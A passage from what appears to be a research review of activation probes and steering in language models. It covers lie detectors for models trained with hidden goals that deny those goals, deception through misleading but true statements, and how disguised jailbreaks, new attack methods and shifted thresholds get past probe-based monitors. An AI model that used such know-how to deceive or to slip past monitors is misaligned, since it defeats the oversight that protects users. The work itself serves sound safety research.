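The failures are hard to interpret because the probe might have missed a lie or the model might not have believed it was lying. One model had learned to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to free users. The probe detected its denials of this goal almost perfectly in conversations with business customers, with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may adopt a different persona with free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. That is possible, but the claim that the probe detects lies becomes hard to test if researchers can explain every missed lie by saying the model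 didn't believe it was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer a similar explanation, with some evidence, for the model with the AUROC of 0.63. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 after they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation.

Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recently got less encouraging results when they tested lie detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie and 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. With prompted lies, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained models. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Seven of the eight models in the hidden-goal test by Hollinsworth and colleagues came from this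 work, so better training data and probes may account for much of the difference between the two studies' results. Still, the UK AISI results show that a detector's accuracy on prompted lies is a poor predictor of its accuracy on lies a model learned in training.

Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive by making misleading statements that were not false. For example, a seller asked whether a car has ever been in an accident might reply that it passed its last inspection. If it did, a truth probe would have no false statement to detect.

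## Jailbreak probes on new requests, disguises and attack types

A probe that monitors a language model will receive prompts unlike those in its training set, including new harmful requests in plain words, familiar requests in disguise, and attack methods its developers had never seen. The published results on such prompts look contradictory. One probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca ranked HarmBench's requests above harmless instructions about 96% of the time, but none of Wang and colleagues' probes flagged more than 30.5% of HarmBench.

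### New harmful requests

The 96% figure comes from Llorente-Saguer, who fitted harm directions for 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each of the four model families has a base version, a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests, and an "abliterated" version, which is a chat model with its weights edited to remove refusal. Each direction came from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. The harmful test prompts were 370 other requests from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. The benign test prompts were 500 Alpaca instructions and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

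Llorente-Saguer first had to strip the punctuation from the end of every prompt, because a classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. All the AdvBench requests ended in a full stop, and almost none of the Alpaca instructions did. Other differences between the sources surely remain. Even a randomly chosen direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74 once its sign was set to favour the right class, so the activations of harmful and benign prompts differ in many ways. The study has no word-count baseline to show how much of this comes from wording.

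The best method had an average AUROC of 0.982. It starts from the difference-of-means direction and adjusts it to increase a smooth approximation of AUROC. The unadjusted direction scored 0.975. The two differed much more at a strict threshold allowing 1% false positives, where the adjusted direction caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the unadjusted one caught 70.6%.

The 79.7% is a somewhat optimistic estimate of performance in use, because Llorente-Saguer set the threshold on the test prompts. It is also imprecise, because 1% of the 750 benign prompts is only seven or eight prompts. For one model, the 95% confidence interval ran from 46% to 84%.

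The AUROC held up well on requests from other collections.

| Harmful prompts | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (used in training) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

These requests are only moderately new, since both collections draw on AdvBench. The XSTest scores are also suspiciously good. XSTest's safe prompts are meant to be hard to tell from harmful ones, yet the probes separated them from harmful requests more accurately than they did ordinary Alpaca instructions. One possible reason is that XSTest consists mostly of questions, while the harmful requests are mostly instructions. A probe that partly distinguished questions from instructions would score well here even if it couldn't tell harmless uses of alarming words, such as killing a Python process, from harmful ones. When Tsatsos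 compared safe and unsafe prompts within XSTest, which removes most of this difference, AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.93. That range is probably a better estimate of how accurate probes are on prompts with alarming words.

Removing refusal from a model made little difference to the probes' performance. With the best method, the AUROC in each abliterated model was within 0.007 of the corresponding chat model's. (Llorente-Saguer's summary gives 0.003, but the results for individual models show larger gaps.) The probes did about as well on base models. They therefore don't depend on detecting a coming refusal, which fits other evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

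The probes depend on the pooling rule. Llorente-Saguer measured a 73-degree angle between the maximum-pooling and last-token directions, and also removed the last-token direction from all the activations at one layer and fitted new directions to what was left. The last-token probe's AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while the maximum-pooling probe's changed by at most 0.02. Removing what looks like the model's harm direction under one pooling rule can therefore leave a harm detector based on another rule intact.

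A new version of the model can disrupt a probe as much as a new request can. In three of the four families, a direction fitted on the base model lost at most 0.010 of AUROC when applied to the chat model. In the fourth, Gemma-3, the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, compared with 0.979 for the chat model's own direction. The gap was much wider at a 1% false positive rate, where the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts and the chat model's own direction caught 75.1%.

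### Familiar requests in disguise

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on the same harmful requests with and without a disguise. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, another safety benchmark, and the disguises were HarmBench templates that surround a request with role play or special instructions. Doda trained the probes only on plain harmful and benign prompts. The probes differ slightly from ordinary linear probes because they first compress the last token's activation into 64 numbers. They flag a prompt if its score is at least 0.5.

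| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| XSTest's safe prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The requests are the same in both conditions, so the templates must have caused the drop. The probes also flagged at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so new collections of requests were not the main difficulty. A lower threshold would catch more disguised requests, but the false-alarm rate on XSTest is already high.

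Using more of the activation did not reliably help. When Doda gave the probes 1,024 numbers instead of 64, detection of disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama, barely changed for Mistral and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo3. The training data contained no disguised prompts, so the probes could not learn which of the extra numbers mattered for detecting them.

Doda also compared the missed jailbreaks with benign prompts and found differences, mostly in ways that the probe could not detect. The 64 dimensions that the probe uses contained only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the vector from the average benign training prompt to the average missed jailbreak. The share would be about 1.6% for a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and it was 9.0% to 12.6% for the vector between plain benign and plain harmful prompts. Some of the difference between the missed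 jailbreaks and benign prompts is presumably the template.

Next, Doda applied the same probes to every token of the missed jailbreaks. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 35% to 55% of them. In these cases, the probe's score always exceeded the threshold somewhere in the request, with an average peak of at least 0.94, but fell to an average of 0.12 to 0.17 by the last token.

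The fall may occur because the last token's activation can reflect the whole template, while an activation inside the request reflects only the text up to that point. The model predicts the start of its reply from the last activation, so if the template has made a compliant opening likely, that activation may contain little that resembles a plain harmful request.

However, the high scores inside the request are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Doda tried flagging a prompt if any of its tokens scored above the threshold. This rule caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every safe prompt in XSTest. With Llama, the highest token score in those safe prompts averaged 0.998, the same as in the harmful requests inside the missed jailbreaks.

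Two things probably contribute to these false alarms. At the word "kill" in "How do I kill a Python process?", the model has not yet processed the words that make the question harmless. The probe also learned only from last tokens, so training did not keep its scores low on other tokens. This rule flags a harmless prompt if even one of its many tokens gets a high score.

Doda's alternative takes the whole sequence into account. It compresses each token's activation into 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to benign prompts. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as movement between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which tends to produce certain activations. The score compares how well the two models explain a new prompt:

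s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

Here zₜ is the compressed activation of token t, and T is the number of tokens in the user's text. A positive score means the sequence looks more like the harmful training prompts. Dividing by T makes the score an average, so one unusual token affects it much less than it would affect a maximum.

With a threshold chosen on plain training prompts, this trajectory model flagged 97% to 98% of the disguised requests. It caught 236 of the 250 that the Llama probe had missed, 106 of the 118 that the Mistral probe had missed, and 310 of the 328 that the OLMo3 probe had missed. False alarms on XSTest also fell a lot, to between 6% and 15%, though even 6% is high for harmless prompts.

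The experiment did not include harmless requests in the same templates, which would have been an important control. Without them, a detector that responded only to the templates would score just as well. This is somewhat concerning because longer XSTest prompts tended to get higher trajectory scores, and templates make prompts longer.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows how much such a control can matter. It tested harmfulness scores on prompts written in base64, which encodes text as an unreadable string of characters. When only the harmful prompts were in base64, AUROCs were between 0.85 and 0.89. When the harmless prompts were encoded too, every type of score became worse at separating the two classes, so the earlier result had depended at least partly on the encoding.

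### Attack methods absent from training

A jailbreak prompt can also use a type of disguise that was not in the probe's training data. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. It reports 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. The methods include fixed openings for the reply, altered spelling and long lists of examples. The main probes used the last token's activation, averaged over all the model's layers.

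The probes classified new attempts that used methods seen in training with more than 80% accuracy for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn.

| Model | Success rate of the best attack | Linear probe's mean accuracy on held-out methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 35% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 62% |
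| Llama-3.2-3B | 14% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | over 90% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | over 60% | 41% |

A small neural network did better than the linear probe on two models and worse on three, so a more flexible probe did not solve the problem. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, though they accept that their probes may have missed universal features.

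That explanation is reasonable, but there are at least two others. One is that a probe could do well on familiar methods just by recognizing which method a prompt uses. If one method works 90% of the time and another 5%, a probe that always predicts success for the first and failure for the second is right at least 90% of the time. This rule uses no information about why an attack works, and it can't make predictions for a new method.

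The threshold may also have been wrong for the held-out methods. Half the attempts in the training data succeeded, but most attacks on most of these models fail. If each held-out set contained all 300 attempts with a method, as the sample sizes suggest, always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate for Llama-3.2-3B and 65% for Gemma. The probes did much worse than that, perhaps because their threshold was fitted to data with a 50% success rate. They might still have scored successful attempts higher than failed ones. AUROC would have shown whether they did, but the study reports only accuracy.

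A probe for harmfulness can't replace one that predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* found that internal harmfulness scores tend to be lower for successful jailbreaks than for failed ones. He et al. found something similar. This makes sense because a disguise that makes a request look harmless to the probe may also help the request get past the model's safety training.

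Probes sometimes transfer well between attack types. *BASIS* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which someone hides text in material such as a web page to take control of a model. Probes for Qwen3-8B trained on one of six types of injection ranked examples of the other five perfectly. This task was easier because the probes only had to detect an injection, not predict whether it would work. The six types are also fairly similar, and one combines several of the others.

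In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried instead to detect when an attack method is new. Their monitor measures how unusual each prompt's activation would be for every known method. It averages these scores over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits poorly three times in a row. It recognized 46% of unseen methods, and a version that used the whole history recognized 65%. Adding either version to an existing safeguard added 7 to 10 percentage points to the share of would-be successful jailbreaks caught. But the monitor is designed for a stream of only attacks, so a real service would first have to separate them from ordinary prompts.

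### A perfect ranking with no detections

A fixed threshold can fail completely even when a probe ranks new prompts perfectly. Consider again the example with the direction (3, 2) and the threshold 9.5. Suppose that a new dataset has the same four prompts in a different format, which adds (−4, −1) to every activation. For any direction w and shift d,

w · (x + d) = w · x + w · d

so every score changes by the same amount, here 3 × (−4) + 2 × (−1) = −14.

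| Prompt | Original score | Score in the new format | Flagged in the new format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 11 | −3 | No |
| Harmful | 21 | 7 | No |
| Benign | 5 | −9 | No |
| Benign | 1 | −13 | No |

Both harmful prompts still score above both benign ones, so the AUROC is 1, but the probe flags neither harmful prompt. A threshold of −4.5 would classify all four prompts correctly.

Shifts like this are common in real data. Fomin held out one dataset at a time and found that the best threshold for a classifier of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of one collection of benign prompts, but the same thresholds flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The threshold in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* similarly blocked far more benign prompts than intended.

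Resetting the threshold on benign prompts of the right kind partly solves the problem and requires no harmful examples. When *Train Once, Transfer Where?* used half of XSTest's safe prompts to set the threshold, false alarms on the other half returned to about 5%. The best probe then caught 86% of the unsafe prompts.

Benign prompts should match what users send. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors on 200 curated prompts from Dolly, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. On prompts from real users, most of the detectors had false-alarm rates above 9%, more than chance could explain. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better on another, though not perfectly.

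Resetting the threshold cannot help much if only the harmful prompts shift, as when an attacker disguises them. Suppose a disguise lowers every harmful score to just above 90% of the benign scores. The AUROC would be 0.90, but a threshold that allows 5% false alarms would catch none of the harmful prompts. *Beyond AUROC* found this combination of high AUROC and few detections in several families of attack.

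In one test in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, the old threshold caught 3% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. An ideal threshold would have caught many more, but still only 25%.

### Comparing the studies

The main studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly.

| Study | Activations used | Negative class in training | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
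| Llorente-Saguer | Maximum over tokens, layer chosen on separate prompts | Alpaca | Plain requests from other collections | AUROC 0.96–0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues | Last token, final layer | Alpaca | Plain requests from other collections | 0–43% caught |
| Doda | Last token | Plain benign prompts | Templates around the requests | 64–87% caught |
| *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* | Last token, average of all layers | Failed jailbreaks | Attack methods | 41–79% accuracy |

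Llorente-Saguer reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues, using similar-looking tests. The choice of metric explains part of the difference, because AUROC is unaffected by a shift in scores that would ruin detection at a fixed threshold. It can't explain all of it, since many of Wang and colleagues' probes flagged more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

The layer matters for some models. In the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer's directions had AUROCs below 0.80 throughout layers 2 to 20 but did very well at layer 22. However, the choice of layer probably doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues got worse results, since they also tried middle layers and still caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Pooling probably doesn't explain the difference either. When Llorente-Saguer used the last token of chat-formatted prompts, the average AUROC in the four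 chat models was 0.993, and the probes caught 90.8% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives, compared with 81.3% for maximum pooling.

The training prompts are a more likely cause. Llorente-Saguer trained on blunt instructions and tested on others. Wang and colleagues trained some of their probes on harmful questions and tested them on instructions, so the phrasing changed along with the requests. If the training prompts are the cause, Llorente-Saguer's result shows that probes can handle new harmful topics in familiar phrasing, and Wang and colleagues' result shows what can happen when the phrasing changes too. Training Llorente-Saguer's directions on harmful questions would test this explanation.

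### The choice of benign prompts

A classifier's measured detection rate can depend as much on the benign test prompts as on the harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer also tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that reads only the text. At 1% false positives, it caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when Alpaca was the benign class, but only 15% to 31% of the same prompts when XSTest's safe prompts were used instead. The rate fell because the threshold had to be much higher to keep XSTest's alarming but harmless questions below it.

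Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, provide an even clearer case. Their score is not a trained probe. They apply the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives a rough prediction of the next token at each point in the prompt. They then measure the uncertainty of that prediction by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The main score is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. If the entropies were 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, for example, two of the three steps would be downward and the score for Llama would be 2/3.

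The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and a third collection, StrongREJECT. The researchers first compared them with ordinary conversations from UltraChat and benign prompts from WildJailbreak, then with the benign prompts in JailbreakBench.

| Model | Average AUROC, UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Average AUROC, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
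| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Both columns use the same harmful collections, models and score, so changing the benign prompts was enough to make an apparently excellent detector do worse than guessing. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects a prompt's structure and not its harmfulness. They attribute the drop to how closely JailbreakBench's benign prompts resemble harmful ones in topic and phrasing. Some of the prompts labelled benign are arguably not, such as a request for an email that asks a user for login details.

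But overlap alone would bring the AUROC close to 0.5, and with Llama it was 0.09 when the harmful prompts came from StrongREJECT. A score that low means the two sets differ consistently, but in the opposite direction. One possible explanation is prompt length, because entropy often falls most at the start of a text, and StrongREJECT's prompts tend to be longer than JailbreakBench's, which are mostly short sentences. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with length and other simple features for future work.

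They also argue that the drop would not mean more false alarms in ordinary use, where most benign prompts are routine. This is a fair point about routine prompts, but a service would still need to handle questions about medical waste or visa problems, two topics in JailbreakBench's benign set.

Matched benign examples can be used to improve a probe as well as test it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared each conversation containing an injection with the same conversation without the attack. Standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual evaluation and 0.87 in this matched comparison. Probes also trained on matched clean conversations reached 0.98 in the matched comparison, at least in applications that were included in their training data.

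## Whether the model uses the directions that probes find

A model can carry information that has no effect on what it does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained some networks on language tasks that required a property such as verb tense, and others on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much it mattered to those predictions.

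A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations of the object tokens changed the model's count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count easily from the same tokens, but changing their activations had little effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this mismatch "the probe causality problem".

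A jailbreak monitor can work even if the model ignores the direction that its probe uses, because a monitor only needs a reliable signal. But if the model acts on a direction, it is harder to dismiss the probe's accuracy as an accident of the dataset. Researchers test this by steering, which in its simplest form means adding a multiple of the direction v to an activation x while the model runs:

x′ = x + c · v

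The later layers then compute their results from x′. If pushing towards "true" makes the answers more truthful, and a random push of similar size does not, the direction has some influence on the answers.

### Steering LLaMA towards truthful answers

The best-known test of this kind is the second half of *Inference-Time Intervention*. Li and colleagues ranked LLaMA-7B's attention heads by the accuracy of their probes, the best of which reached 83.3%, and selected the top K. Each time the model generated a token, they added the vector

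α · σ · θ

to the output of each selected head. Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. After trying various settings on 81 questions, they chose K = 48 and α = 15, so the output of each of the 48 heads moved by 15 standard deviations.

The table shows the results for two chat models built from LLaMA-7B. Because "no comment" counts as truthful, the main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

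| Model | Truthful, before | Truthful, after | Truthful × informative, before | Truthful × informative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

The headline result was Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1%. The intervention made Alpaca only slightly less helpful, but it made Vicuna noticeably less so. Dividing the scores in the table shows that Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. In LLaMA-7B, strengthening the intervention raised the combined score up to a point, then lowered it.

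It is less clear that steering helped the models use information they had already learned. In one comparison, steering raised the share of LLaMA-7B's written answers that were truthful from 31.6% to 45.1%, but raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the same questions only from 25.7% to 28.8%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change in how the model answers, perhaps towards the denials that are common among TruthfulQA's true answers. However, steering with the same directions raised accuracy on three other sets of questions by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, which probably would not have happened if the change only suited TruthfulQA's wording.

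Steering also scored lower than putting worked examples in the prompt. When Li and colleagues allowed each method to use 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B's combined score was 43.5% with steering, 49.5% with worked examples, and 51.4% with both.

Their comparison of directions has lasted better than the scores. They tuned the strength separately for each one.

| Direction added to LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative |
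|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| The probe's own weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

Steering along the probe's weights gained 4.3 points, and steering along the difference of means gained 11.8. The difference of means also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more, so part of its advantage may be that the model could be steered more strongly along it. The probes were still useful for choosing which heads to steer. Steering every head along the difference of means gave only 35.4%, so heads with accurate probes seem to matter more for truthful answers.

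Researchers still study steering on TruthfulQA with newer models and treat it as a trade-off. *Steer2Edit* (2026) compares methods by how much performance on mathematics, coding and common-sense questions they lose for a given gain in truthfulness. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) measured one source of this loss in a method that pushes activations harder the more faulty they look. With the plain difference-of-means direction, the method pushed correct reasoning 39% as hard as faulty reasoning.

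### Why a good classifier can steer badly

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the probe's weights have a weak effect because logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel out unrelated properties that would blur the boundary between the classes. The tilt improves classification, but adding the tilted direction to an activation also changes those unrelated properties.

For example, suppose that a statement being true adds (1, 0) to its activation and being false adds (−1, 0), while the topic adds (2, 2) for geography and (−2, −2) for history. The difference-of-means direction is (2, 0). Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), along which the topic has no effect.

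| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, geography | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, history | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, geography | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, history | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

With a threshold of 0, logistic regression classifies all four statements correctly and the difference of means gets two wrong. For steering, however, the difference of means works better. Adding its direction, (2, 0), to the false geography statement gives (3, 2), the activation of the true one. Adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), gives (2, 1). The logistic regression probe gives this the same score as a true statement, but the addition also halves the topic's contribution, and no statement in the data has this activation.

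To test this on real models, Marks and Tegmark first found the activations that affect a model's judgement of a statement. They gave LLaMA-2 the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced its activations one at a time with those from the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to call it true, so they steered those activations.

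They then showed the models statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and recorded PD, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They summarized the effect of steering false statements as

NIE = (PD\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

where PD⁻ is the average for false statements, PD⁺ is the average for true ones, and PD\* is the average for false statements after steering. NIE stands for normalized indirect effect. If PD⁻ is −0.4, PD⁺ is 0.6 and steering raises the false statements to 0.1, the NIE is 0.5, which means that steering closed half the gap.

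| Data used to fit the direction | Method | NIE, LLaMA-2-13B | NIE, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Number comparisons, both ways round | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Number comparisons, both ways round | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
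| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Marks and Tegmark also steered the model towards treating true statements as false. Across both experiments, they made 16 comparisons between directions fitted to true and false statements, and the difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of them, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The difference of means had a much larger advantage in the 13-billion-parameter model.

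The direction in the last row of the table tracks likelihood and makes a poor truth probe, but steering along it still closed about 70% of the gap in both models. This is probably because truth and likelihood are correlated in the Spanish statements, so making a statement seem more probable had nearly the same effect as making it seem true. A researcher who ran only this steering test could have mistaken a likelihood direction for a truth direction.

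### Detecting and steering three behaviours

In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio tested whether the same pattern holds for probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did not test jailbreak prompts or TruthfulQA, so their results are only indirect evidence about those.

They used logistic regression with last-token, mean and attention pooling, and difference of means with last-token and mean pooling. The table gives AUROCs on datasets not used in training.

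| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high stakes, but the difference of means was best for steering. Bajwa and Poesio measured steering with a version of the NIE, asking the model whether a conversation contained the behaviour. With the strongest steering on the high-stakes dataset, the NIE was 1.34 for the difference of means and 0.32 for logistic regression, both with mean pooling. On a dataset of deceptive role-play, the figures were 0.35 and 0.04.

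Sycophancy reversed the pattern. The difference of means detected best, and logistic regression with attention pooling steered best, with an NIE of 0.77.

The reversal probably comes more from pooling than from the two methods. With mean pooling, logistic regression detected better than the difference of means in all three columns of the table, but Bajwa and Poesio ranked the difference of means higher for steering all three behaviours. In the sycophancy data, the honest and sycophantic replies differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference. The best sycophancy detector used only the last token, and Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it.

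A more serious problem for steering experiments is that steering often affected the model's judgements and its behaviour differently. Bajwa and Poesio also had another language model rate the steered model's own replies from 1 to 10. At the push that gave an NIE of 1.34, the average rating for treating the situation as high-stakes rose only from 1.67 to 2.38, while the rating for coherence fell from 6.21 to 3.92. For sycophancy, a moderate push along the difference of means raised the behaviour rating from about 1 to 9.42, while the NIE fell to −0.92. The steered model agreed with false claims but was less likely to identify sycophancy in a conversation. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgements, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

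The best layer for detection was also not always a good layer for steering. For high stakes and sycophancy, detection peaked at layers 20 and 19, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. Similarly, in the counting models, the information was easiest to read after it had stopped affecting the output.

Other studies have looked for ways to predict whether steering along a direction will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the classes were and how well steering worked. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a better predictor is how closely the difference within each pair of training examples aligns with the average difference.

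### Recognizing harm and refusing

For harmful prompts, the main uncertainty is whether a probe detects harm or the model's upcoming refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one difference-of-means direction largely controls whether chat models refuse, and that adding it to their activations makes them refuse harmless requests. The paper computed the direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it may also represent harm.

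Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, challenged that assumption by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The second token comes slightly later because chat formatting adds markers after the instruction. At each token, they averaged the activations separately for harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They then examined the model's mistakes.

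| Instruction | At the end of the instruction, it resembles | At the end of the whole prompt, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful instructions | Accepted instructions |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless instructions | Refused instructions |

The activations at the end of the instruction therefore reflect whether the instruction is harmful, and those a few tokens later reflect whether the model will refuse. The test only works with prompts that the model handles wrongly, because harm and refusal always occur together when the model behaves as intended.

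The two tokens give different directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed a harmless instruction, such as one about making a cake, with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

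The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a push towards refusal should not produce the word "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless prompt, but a push towards refusal would also make "No" more likely, so the model could give that answer even if its judgement had changed. Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal direction also produces "No" when the prompt is about making a bomb. A reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing. The reply was that the direction seems to trigger words associated with refusal, which is shallower than a decision to decline.

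This distinction helps explain why some probes miss successful jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that for some types of jailbreak, the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal was still strong. A probe that relies on the refusal signal would miss those attacks, which may be why the last-token probes of He and colleagues classified many successful jailbreaks as safe. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of successful persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, the harmfulness signal did not stay strong for every type of jailbreak, so moving the probe to an earlier token would not completely solve the problem.

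Other evidence also points to separate signals for recognizing harm and for refusing. Llorente-Saguer's probes worked almost as well in models without refusal, and *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and trains models to link the two more tightly. Refusal may not be a single signal either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model lacks an ability. Steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so directions that represent different things can still have nearly the same effect on behaviour.

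### A push towards truth or towards a word

Steering experiments on truth have a problem similar to the one with "No". If a model can only answer "True" or "False", steering along a direction may change its answers by making one of the words more likely, regardless of whether the statement is true.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling it to judge statements deceptively. The general truth direction from *Truth is Universal* still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing this direction from one layer changed 18.1% of the model's answers, while removing a few randomly chosen components changed 0.7%, so the model uses something along this direction.

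They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into thousands of components, which are simpler patterns whose sum approximates each activation. Removing the 16 components most closely aligned with the probe changed only about 6% of the answers. Removing another 16 that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output changed 12%. The components most closely aligned with the probe are therefore mostly not the ones that most affect the model's answers, at least in the single layer they studied.

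Removing the 16 influential components lowered the model's accuracy on 800 statements from 40% to 33%, so it did not make the model more honest. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" for 710 of the statements, but 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with only 4% of the "False" ones. The components seem to push the model towards answering "True" more than towards the correct answer.

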